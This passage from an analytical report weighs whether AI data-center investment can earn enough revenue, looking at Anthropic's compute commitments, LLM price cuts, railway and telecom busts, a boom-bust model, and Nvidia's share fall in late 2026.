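| 5 years | $26 billion | $53 billion | $38 billion |
| 6 years | $23 billion | $46 billion | $33 billion |

Whether revenue can pay for the investment depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful, which nobody knows yet. A five-year-old chip may still run, but customers will pay little for it if a new one does the same work with far less electricity. If the equipment's earnings fall 30 percent a year, it has to earn about $45 billion in its first year to pay for itself over five, because it will earn only about $11 billion in the fifth.

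Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. In one large project for Anthropic, about 70 percent of the borrowed money went to chips and 30 percent to data centers. If the buildings last 20 years and the chips last five, a $100 billion investment split this way has to earn about $22 billion a year, or about $32 billion if the chips last only three years.

### How much revenue the industry needs

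Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion in capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

If the equipment lasts five years, the cost of capital is 10 percent and the margin is 50 percent, one year of such spending requires about $390 billion of revenue in each of the next five years. If the four companies spent the same amount every year through 2030, they would then have five years' worth of equipment in use, and it would need to bring in nearly $2 trillion a year. This estimate overstates the revenue needed from AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and the other companies have uses for servers besides AI. But it leaves out spending by Oracle, SpaceX and the many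 private firms that are building data centers.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, used a quicker method in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He started with Nvidia's expected annualized sales to data centers, $150 billion, and doubled them because chips make up about half the cost of a data center. He doubled the result again so that the companies using the chips could keep a 50 percent margin, which gave $600 billion in required revenue. The $740 billion planned for 2026 already includes buildings, so doubling it once gives about $1.5 trillion. Cahn's method gives a lower answer than the annual calculation because it leaves out the cost of capital.

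More detailed estimates are higher still. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, estimate that the biggest builders need $13 trillion to $18 trillion of revenue over ten years to justify their investments. They also cite estimates collected by Callum Williams of The Economist, in which the companies will need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of added AI revenue a year by 2030. Each estimate depends on judgments about how fast equipment wears out, what return investors require, how much tax the companies pay and when the revenue arrives. Forecasters who make similar judgments will get similar answers, so the agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

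Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the required revenue is five to six times what the companies now make from AI, on very generous assumptions. That implies current revenue of around $500 billion, nearly three times Exponential View's figure of $175 billion. The higher figure probably includes income that AI only helps to produce, such as better-targeted advertising. AI revenue has to grow by about 50 percent a year until the end of 2030 if it starts from $500 billion, or by 80 to 90 percent a year if it starts from $175 billion.

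Both rates are well below what the leading developers have achieved this year, but four more years of such growth would be extraordinary for an industry already this large. Exponential View also found that AI revenue barely exceeds depreciation, the share of the equipment's cost charged to each year. That leaves almost nothing for electricity and staff, let alone a return for investors.

### Where the money comes from

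For most of the boom, the largest builders could pay for data centers out of profits from advertising, software and online shopping, but that is becoming difficult. Free cash flow, the cash a business has left after capital spending, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, according to The Next Web's "Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out" (October 2026). A company with negative free cash flow has to spend its savings, borrow, sell shares or build less.

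JPMorgan Chase forecast in 2025 that data centers would need about $700 billion in 2026, which the companies could probably raise from their own cash and highly rated bonds. By 2030 it expected them to need more than $1.4 trillion a year, which would exceed what those sources could supply. Storm (2025), an economist at Delft University of Technology, treats this borrowing as one of the main dangers in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*. Storm points out that big technology companies borrowed $75 billion through highly rated bonds in September and October 2025 alone, compared with an average of $32 billion a year between 2015 and 2024.

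AI developers such as Anthropic mostly leave the borrowing to others. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The builders borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

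Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the purpose. The company buys Google's AI chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the loans with the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and the chip designer Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centers, and Google covers part of the risk that the company leasing them fails to pay its rent.

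Most of the Broadcom-backed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent. The lenders without a guarantee are also repaid last, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference in rates. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit on compute in the near term, since investors agreed to much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly.

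That is good evidence that developers can borrow through their suppliers, but weaker evidence that the debt is safe, because a Google or Broadcom guarantee moves the risk to companies that also lose business if AI spending falls. The interest rate matters less than how long the chips stay useful. Over five years, equipment worth $100 billion has to earn $23.6 billion a year at 5.75 percent interest and $25.4 billion at 8.5 percent. Shortening its useful life from five years to three raises the required annual earnings by far more than that difference.

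### Which commitments Anthropic can cancel

Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 lists $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with payments running to 2045. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

Anthropic can leave some of its largest cloud contracts more easily than others. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the updated minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

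| Supplier | Amount | End of term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | After a similar breach by Microsoft, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
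| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three minimums, $276.2 billion in all, even if it does not need the capacity. It pays only as the suppliers deliver, so a late data center delays the payments. The agreements with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are much more flexible because either company can cancel them. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, so leaving them would save Anthropic up to $37 billion a year. SpaceXAI would then have to find another tenant for the chips, probably when other developers were cutting back too. If SpaceXAI canceled while computing power was still scarce, Anthropic would have trouble replacing the capacity.

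Yicai reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments carry termination rights or conditions that must be met before the arrangements take effect, such as suppliers securing financing, finishing their buildings and getting regulatory approval. These conditions would protect Anthropic from paying for data centers that never open, but much less from a fall in demand.

Much less is public about OpenAI. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI has not published the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that total it could cancel or how far it has since revised its plans.

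### If Anthropic's growth slowed

Anthropic has agreed to spend far more than its customers have agreed to pay it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. In June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly 1 percent of what Anthropic has agreed to spend. The company now offers discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending for several years.

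Anthropic's payment schedule gives a rough idea of the revenue it needs. If committed payments were its only compute costs and compute still took 58 percent of revenue, it would need about $122 billion of revenue in the twelve months to September 2027. From then until the end of 2030, payments average $117 billion a year, which would require about $200 billion of annual revenue. To reach that from October's annualized $81 billion, revenue would have to grow by around 40 percent a year, far more slowly than it has grown so far.

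Anthropic could also survive a long period of disappointing revenue. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. In November it raised another $81.3 billion in a record initial public offering (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Suppose revenue stayed at October's annualized level and other costs stayed at about $23 billion a year, their third-quarter level without the donation charges. Anthropic would lose about $12 billion in the first year and $59 billion in each later year, and its money would last just past the end of 2030. If revenue fell by half, the money would run out around the middle of 2029.

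These calculations ignore interest, taxes, new fundraising and any savings from leaving SpaceXAI, so they show only the size of the cushion. Google has agreed to invest up to $20 billion more in Anthropic, though it can delay money linked to revenue targets. Anthropic has always exceeded those targets, but a fall in demand would put both its sales and this funding at risk when it most needed the money.

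Slower growth would also affect progress long before anyone went bankrupt. A developer that wanted to protect its cash would probably start by ordering less compute for future models. Customers would then see smaller improvements and have less reason to spend more. A financial problem could therefore slow capability gains even if the scaling laws still held.

### What falling prices do to revenue

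LLM prices fell sharply between June and October 2026 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The table lists the main cuts.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI | Cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80% |
| August 21 | OpenAI | Cut the price of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol by about 20% for three months |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Released Fable 5.1 with a 75% lower charge for rereading stored text |
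| September 22 | Anthropic | Released Opus 5.5, about 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5 |
| September 22 | OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Sol at half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol |

Woolf estimates that the Fable change made coding agents 70 to 75 percent cheaper to run, even though the basic prices stayed the same. These agents benefit because they reread the whole conversation at every step. The saving is smaller for jobs where new text makes up more of the bill.

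A price cut can come from efficiency or competition, but only a cut driven by competition necessarily hurts returns. If a new model needs 40 percent less computing power for each answer, a developer can charge 40 percent less and still earn the same amount from each chip if the chips stay just as busy. That requires customers to use about 67 percent more answers. If the developer cuts prices only to match a rival, it earns less from each chip at any level of use.

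Lower computing needs and competition both pushed AI prices down in 2026. Anthropic attributed Opus 5.5's lower price to its lower computing needs, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for its cuts. But OpenAI's chart of price and quality showed that, without its 80 percent price cut, GPT-5.6 Luna would have compared unfavorably with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so any cloud company can run them and compete on price. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said in *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) that the price war was reducing Anthropic's and OpenAI's ability to profit from AI.

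So far, customers have used more tokens as prices have fallen. The software company Vercel runs a service that passes requests to many models. The cost per token on that service fell by 57 percent between April and October, while total spending rose. Customers must therefore have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens, although some of the growth may have come from new customers.

Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $600 million, only about 3 percent of what it would have earned otherwise. That understates the effect of the September cuts, because Opus 5.5 came out only eight days before the quarter ended. In October, the model's first full month, Anthropic's annualized revenue still rose 14 percent. Higher use seems to have more than made up for the lower prices, at least at first.

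### The case that returns will fall short

Storm made one of the strongest statements of this view in December 2025, arguing that developers' costs would rise faster than their revenue because newer models use so many more tokens. In his figures, the price of a million tokens fell from $20 in late 2022 to $0.40 in August 2025, but a typical business request grew from 220 tokens to 22,000, so the cost of a request roughly doubled, from about 0.4 cents to 0.9 cents. He expected cheap Chinese models to stop American developers from charging enough to cover that cost. In his example, a news website that processes 500 million tokens a month would pay $70 for DeepSeek's R1 and $3,750 for OpenAI's o1.

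Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue fell by four-fifths in the period when Storm expected costs to grow faster than revenue, and customers paid for longer answers because those answers could complete whole tasks. Storm also thought that larger models had little left to gain, but that has not proved true in 2026. His argument about hardware has held up better. He expects specialized chips to become obsolete within two or three years, so lenders' collateral could lose most of its value before the debt is repaid. If he is right, the industry needs about 50% more revenue than the five-year estimates suggest.

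Bernstein and Cummings accept that AI will transform much of the economy and that somebody will probably make a lot of money from it, but they doubt the money will arrive in time. In 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60. Both losses were more than double Uber's per dollar of revenue in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. The comparison is already out of date for Anthropic, whose operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. Bernstein and Cummings are more persuasive about how closely the companies depend on each other. If open models took the AI developers' customers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would sell less computing power, and their stakes in those developers would lose value.

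Some customers are already questioning whether their AI spending is worthwhile. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, mostly on Claude Code, according to an opinion article for Morningstar by the fund manager Roger Montgomery. Uber's chief operating officer said the company could not yet connect the spending to more useful features for its customers. Bernstein and Cummings report that large companies, including AT&T, are moving more of their work to open models.

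### The case that returns will suffice

Optimists can point out that revenue has grown faster than nearly everyone forecast, and that Anthropic can meet its commitments with much slower growth from now on. In the third quarter, Anthropic was short of computing power and paid extra for capacity at short notice, which it would not have needed to do if the industry had built too much.

The shortage also helps owners of older chips. As long as customers want more computing power than suppliers can deliver, old chips can handle simpler requests while new ones run the best models. Chips may therefore keep bringing in revenue for five years or more, even though Nvidia releases a better one every year. But once capacity catches up with demand, customers will abandon the oldest and least efficient chips first.

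Revenue of $3 trillion a year also does not look impossible compared with the value of the work AI might do. It is about 7.5 percent of the more than $40 trillion of value that Anthropic attributes to knowledge workers each year. Employers might gladly pay that much if AI made their staff 20 percent more productive, but competition among AI providers could give them the same benefit for much less.

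The companies order chips in stages, so they can build less than planned if demand is lower than expected, although signed contracts limit how quickly they can cut back. The largest builders also earn enough from their other businesses to survive some bad investments, unlike the startups that led the market for expert system software.

The optimists have better evidence about the next year or so, at least for Anthropic. The skeptics are more convincing about the whole industry by 2030, because their revenue target requires several more years of very fast growth, chips that last, and prices that stay well above cost. If the industry misses that target, the leading developers might survive, but many of those who paid for the equipment would earn less than they expected, and some would lose money.

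### What each side should expect in 2027 and 2028

The thresholds below follow from the estimates above and are approximate. Industry revenue uses Exponential View's narrower count.

| What to check | If returns are on course | If they are falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Industry revenue | About $325 billion a year by mid-2027 and $600 billion by mid-2028 | Growth drops well below 80 percent a year while companies keep buying equipment at the same rate |
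| Anthropic's revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | $120 billion or more | Close to the $71 billion of payments due in that period |
| Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue | Falls below 50 cents as cheaper long-term capacity arrives | Stays near 58 cents or rises after the short-term rentals end |
| Anthropic's SpaceXAI contracts | Anthropic keeps them, or moves to cheaper capacity and fills it | Anthropic cancels them and replaces little of the capacity |
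| Older chips | Owners still rent out four-year-old chips at a profit | Owners write off chips after two or three years |
| Free cash flow at the largest builders | Recovers because AI revenue is rising | Stays negative, or recovers only because they stop building |
| Lending | Investors accept more debt without guarantees from suppliers | Lenders demand much higher interest or refuse to renew loans |

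Investors were already becoming more careful in the autumn of 2026. Yicai reported that OpenAI had cut its target for a new funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it wanted from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. But Anthropic held a record share sale a few weeks later, so investors had not turned against the whole industry.

A fall in chip orders would be harder to interpret than any of these signs, because developers may need fewer chips to earn the same revenue if models keep getting cheaper to run. Needing fewer chips would help Anthropic's profits but hurt anyone who had just borrowed to build a data center.

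## Which kinds of bust remain possible

A difference between this boom and earlier ones may make one kind of bust less likely without affecting another. For example, a lender can lose money on a data center even if the developer renting it survives, and a developer can fail while its customers switch to a rival's model. The table shows how each of the four claimed differences might affect each of the four kinds of bust.

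| Claimed difference | Research-funding winter | Vendor collapse | Investment bust | Capability stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable scaling | Less likely | More likely | Larger | Less likely |
| General-purpose systems | Less likely | Mixed effect | Larger | No protection |
| Gains that don't depend on one application | Less likely | Little effect | Slightly smaller | Less likely |
| Wide use and large revenue | Mixed effect | Less likely for the leaders | Little protection | Less likely |

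Most of the differences make a research-funding winter less likely. A critic today would have trouble arguing, as Lighthill could, that general methods have failed and that faster computers barely help. General-purpose systems give defense, health and energy agencies separate reasons to pay for research, so if one application disappoints, as machine translation did, the others still justify the work. Revenue pays for a great deal of research, but it also makes that research depend on sales.

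Predictable scaling probably makes a vendor collapse more likely. Any company with enough money can follow a public recipe, so several end up with similar models and compete on price. Selling a general-purpose system protects a vendor if one industry stops buying, but not if a rival sells an equally general system for less. Progress that doesn't depend on particular applications does little for a vendor, which has to pay for its next model whichever applications succeed. Revenue does help the leaders, and it gives Anthropic a cushion that the expert system vendors never had. Many smaller companies that build on other firms' models have no such cushion, so most AI vendors could fail while the biggest prospered. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) calls this a shakeout and notes that it can happen during a sustained boom.

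The differences offer the least protection against an investment bust. Lenders will finance a bigger project when they trust the technical forecast, and every builder can trust the same forecast at the same time. General-purpose systems also encourage big projects, because nobody can say how large a market that includes most office work could become. Not depending on a single application helps a little, because the owner of a data center can rent the same chips to a drug company if law firms stop paying. Large revenue protects investors only if it exceeds what they assumed when they bought.

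Scaling laws make a capability stall less likely by helping developers choose which training runs to fund, and revenue helps fund them. Research can also continue when one application fails. But nearly all the leading systems share the same basic design, so if that design stopped improving, all of its uses would be affected at once. An investment bust could also cause a stall by cutting the supply of compute before developers reached any technical limit.

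### Railways and fiber-optic cable

Investors have lost heavily on technologies even as more people used them every year, and British railways in the 1840s are the classic case. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2025) notes that even Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill bought railway shares. Buyers often paid a deposit of about a tenth of a share's price and owed the rest when the company called for it, so they could commit to far more construction than they had cash for.

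Between 1845 and 1850, passenger journeys rose from about 30 million a year to nearly 70 million, while railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value. The network had grown slightly faster than traffic, from about 2,400 miles to about 6,000, so the companies had more track to pay for per journey, and some of the new lines competed for the same travelers.

AI developers have made similar promises by signing leases on unfinished data centers. The American railroads of the 1870s are a closer match for the lenders' situation. According to EconoFact, the railroads borrowed heavily until they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted. Many went bankrupt, one of New York's biggest banks failed with them, and the panic of 1873 followed.

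The internet and telecom crash of 2000 to 2002 also happened while use was growing. The share of Americans online rose by ten percentage points in about a year, and internet traffic roughly doubled each year. Yet the Nasdaq index, which contained most of the technology companies, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. The Economist counts 135 big dotcom companies that failed.

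Smith (2025) reports in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* that telecom companies laid more than 80 million miles of fiber-optic cable across the United States, relying on WorldCom's claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would have grown almost 13-fold a year, but it actually grew twofold. A network built for two years of growth at the claimed rate would have had nearly 40 times the capacity it needed. Four years after the dot-com crash, 85 to 95 percent of the fiber laid in the 1990s was still unused. Shares in Corning, the largest maker of optical fiber, fell from nearly $100 to about $1, and revenue at the equipment maker Ciena fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million.

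The number of tokens that AI models process recently grew 14-fold in a year, slightly faster than the growth WorldCom claimed. The growth in tokens is real, and suppliers were short of computing power in 2026, so AI has nothing like the unused fiber of 2002. But a builder who assumed that this growth would continue for several years could build too much, as the telecom companies did, even with accurate data.

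After the railway and telecom crashes, the public still benefited from the track and fiber that investors had paid for. Both last for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply and put them to use. An AI crash would leave less behind, because most of the money goes into chips, which go out of date in a few years.

### Whether research money would survive

Federal funding for AI research at first survived the collapse of the LISP machine market because it did not come from the companies in trouble. Much of the most expensive research now takes place inside the firms that an investment bust would hit. Senator says researchers have moved from universities to industry because of commercial interest and the huge infrastructure that large models need.

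Corporate laboratories can shrink quickly. Bell Labs, which had worked on chess machines and digit recognition, belonged to the telephone-equipment maker Lucent by the time of the telecom crash. Lucent cut its workforce drastically, and the laboratory lost many of its researchers. An AI developer in the same position would probably cut research with distant or uncertain returns and protect work on its next model, since most of its sales depend on recent releases.

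Developers' contracts could limit the damage to research for a while. Anthropic has to pay its main cloud suppliers even for capacity it does not need. If customers left, some of the chips that had been serving them could run experiments at little extra cost. Anthropic's researchers might briefly have more compute than before, but only while the company could pay its bills.

Governments could also make up part of the loss, and competition between the United States and China gives both a reason to. But public funding may also depend on the mood in the industry. Senator warns that companies racing one another could deploy AI without understanding the risks and cause a disaster, which would almost certainly bring heavy regulation and dry up funding for products and research. Without such a disaster, a sharp cut in company research looks more likely than a general winter lasting five years or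 more.

### A mathematical model of boom and bust

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a model in which booms and busts arise without any outside shock. It contains ten technologies, each with links to about five others. For each technology, the model follows supply (x), demand (y), investment (z) and market capacity (u), the level at which demand stops growing:

- Supply: dx/dt = bz − dx
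- Demand: dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy
- Investment: dz/dt = αxy − cz
- Capacity: du/dt = σ × max(0, G)

The left side of each equation is a quantity's rate of change over time, and b, c, d and r are constants. Supply grows with investment and wears out. Demand recovers toward the market's capacity but falls as customers get what they wanted. Sales attract further investment at a rate that depends on α. G is the amount by which demand for related technologies exceeds demand for this one, and σ sets how strongly G raises capacity, which never shrinks.

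The cycles occur because supply takes time to build. Strong demand attracts investment, but companies are still expanding when they begin to run out of customers. Sales and investment then fall until demand recovers, and the process starts again.

For a single technology with a fixed capacity, the model settles down if α is only moderately high and cycles indefinitely if α passes a threshold. With the paper's example values, the threshold is about 0.005 at a capacity of 100. The threshold is inversely proportional to capacity, so doubling the size of the market halves it. At an α of 0.001, cycles would begin once capacity passed about 500. A market that was stable when small can therefore become unstable as it grows, even if investors behave as they did before.

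When the technologies influence one another strongly enough, capacity keeps growing through the busts. Demand can then climb higher before it runs out, which attracts more investment, and each boom and bust is generally larger than the last. The swings are also chaotic, meaning a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different path later.

Roman and Bertolotti chose their constants to illustrate kinds of behavior, not to match a real industry. They compare the boom-and-bust pattern mainly with sales of NFTs, a type of digital collectible, based on the shapes of the curves. The model has no prices, profits or debts, and all ten technologies have the same constants. It also assumes that demand, once met, goes away for a while. This suits cars or game consoles better than AI, since people who get a useful answer often ask another question. In the chaotic case, demand eventually collapses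 to zero, which did not happen to railways or the internet.

Roman and Bertolotti's policy advice is also hard to reconcile with their results. They recommend helping innovations spread between fields, but in their full model faster spread is one of the triggers of the cycles. They answer that the shape of the network matters, because markets that depend on a few central hubs become unstable sooner. That is a plausible worry about an industry that buys so many of its chips from Nvidia. The model gives a good reason not to mistake a growing market for a stable one, but it cannot show when a bust will come or how likely it is, and they do not claim that one is inevitable.

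### Where investors' money goes

Data on actual companies is more reassuring about AI as a whole. Beating, a Chinese technology outlet, collected the histories of 914 AI companies, including 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, and published the results in Huxiu as *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and came to see bubbles differently", 2026). The companies belong to at least fifteen investment themes, from expert systems to robots.

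Beating found that investors often move money out of a particular AI theme but rarely out of AI altogether. In 14 of the 84 cases where it could compare a theme's funding with the previous year's, funding had fallen by more than half. Companies selling AI and automation software to businesses raised $5.1 billion in 2021 but averaged less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years. Meanwhile, funding for developers of the most advanced models rose from about $1.1 billion in 2022 to $18.0 billion in 2023. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited in Beating, global private investment in AI fell 28 percent between 2021 and 2023, then more than tripled by 2025.

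Investors sometimes return to a field they have left. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Most of the original companies did not benefit, since Waymo alone received 68 percent of the field's funding from 2024 to 2026. An investor who had predicted the revival could still have lost their entire investment by choosing the wrong company.

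Beating identifies one period, the late 1980s and early 1990s, when money and people left AI together. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

Beating's data limit what its study can prove. Its staff looked for important companies in industry rankings, stock exchange listings, databases of failed startups and research reports, so small firms that failed quietly are probably missing, particularly from the early decades. Only 25 of the companies in the study closed or were sold before 2009. The yearly investment totals begin in 2013, so they include only one real downturn.

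Investors also probably couldn't move money between themes so easily now. Developers of the most advanced models raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, while self-driving, AI chips and AI drug discovery together raised about $43 billion. If investors took half their money out of the model developers, funding for the other three themes would have to more than quadruple to absorb it. Beating also finds that much of the boom's funding has shifted from venture capital to big companies' own cash and to bonds. A venture fund that specializes in AI will usually look for another AI company, but a bondholder can switch to government debt.

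### How often technologies recover

The Economist estimated that about six in ten technologies that disappoint after early excitement never recover. People who expect a crash often expect a recovery to follow, as in the "hype cycle" popularized by the research firm Gartner, in which excitement over a new technology gives way to disappointment and then to widespread use. The Economist used Gartner's own data on dozens of technologies, extending a 2016 analysis by the investor Michael Mullany. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle. Some, such as cloud computing, spread widely without a bust.

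These proportions depend on which technologies Gartner chose to track and on a subjective judgment of public mood. They also count carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers equally with the internet. Language models have hundreds of millions of weekly users, which most of the technologies that disappeared never had, so their chance of recovering from a crash is probably much better than four in ten. This is little evidence about whether today's AI companies would recover with them.

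Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, companies shut down their pilot projects and research funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the boom deflates slowly without a crash. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world. Senator's example of an explosion is the internet.

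The internet also shows that an explosion does not protect investors who buy at the wrong time. It changed the world, but people who bought technology shares in March 2000 lost most of their money. Senator's categories mostly concern what becomes of the technology, so an AI explosion and an AI investment bust could happen in the same decade.

### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

AI stocks fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia's shares reached a record close on October 6, the same day the S&P 500 index of large American companies peaked, according to Euronews' *What could Nvidia be worth without Jensen Huang?* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell more than 9 percent on November 5, and were by then 24 percent below their record, according to Puri's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record* (2026). AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026)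 describes a "wipeout" that day for companies tied to AI data centers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned after revelations about his private life that also raised national security concerns. *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the company announced the resignation on November 12, and that its shares fell as much as 14.3 percent during the day before closing 4.3 percent lower. Over the five trading days to November 13, Nvidia's shares fell 12.75 percent while the main American indexes rose (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise*, 2026), so that week's fall was mostly specific to Nvidia.

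Nvidia's shares reached their lowest point on November 20, when Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, was examining possible accounting issues at the company. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) reports a close of $125.53 and a total loss of about $2.7 trillion since October. Beating reports a fall of 46 percent in seven weeks. Reuters stressed that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing.

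Other shares also fell heavily that day. Troise and Veiga (2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*) report that the S&P 500 lost 3.7 percent, leaving it more than 10 percent below its October high. The main Japanese and South Korean indexes each fell more than 5 percent. Anthropic, which had begun trading the day before, fell 9.1 percent. Troise and Veiga link the sell-off partly to doubts about AI companies' valuations and spending, and partly to midterm elections where some candidates had called for a slowdown in data center construction.

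On November 23, the next trading day, Nvidia's board rehired Huang. According to The Bull's *Nvidia Shares Coming Off Record Day, But What Comes Next?* (2026), the shares rose 31.5 percent to $165.05. That left them about 30 percent below their record.

The timing roughly separates the causes. About half of the $2.7 trillion loss came before the scandal, so Huang's departure cannot explain that part. Nvidia lost about another $1.3 trillion after November 5 and regained almost $1 trillion of it on the day he returned, which suggests that much of the later fall was specific to the company. But the shares closed only 4.3 percent lower on the day he resigned, and they rose by more than seven times that percentage when he returned. Some buyers on November 23 were probably responding to the low price as well as to Huang.

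Nvidia's business was growing quickly throughout. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25, about twice that of a year earlier, and a company forecast of about $130 billion for the next quarter. If annual profit is taken as four times that quarter's profit, investors were paying around $22 for each dollar of it at the October record and less than $12 at the November low. That was a low price for a company whose sales had just doubled, and many investors must have expected profits to fall or distrusted the accounts.

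They had some reason to give the revenue less weight, because sales reflect orders that customers placed earlier. Chipmakers had record sales in 2000, the year before sales fell by a third. Nvidia's results are good evidence that demand was strong in the autumn of 2026, but much weaker evidence about demand in 2028.

The episode was not an investment bust, if a bust means a fall of about half that lasts a year or more. Nvidia's fall came close to that size for one day, but the recovery began on the next trading day, and KTBB's *Nvidia and other AI stocks recover more of their losses* (2026) reports further gains on December 1. The October record could still prove to be the peak of the boom if prices fall again, but the fall would have to last until at least the autumn of 2027 to count as a bust.
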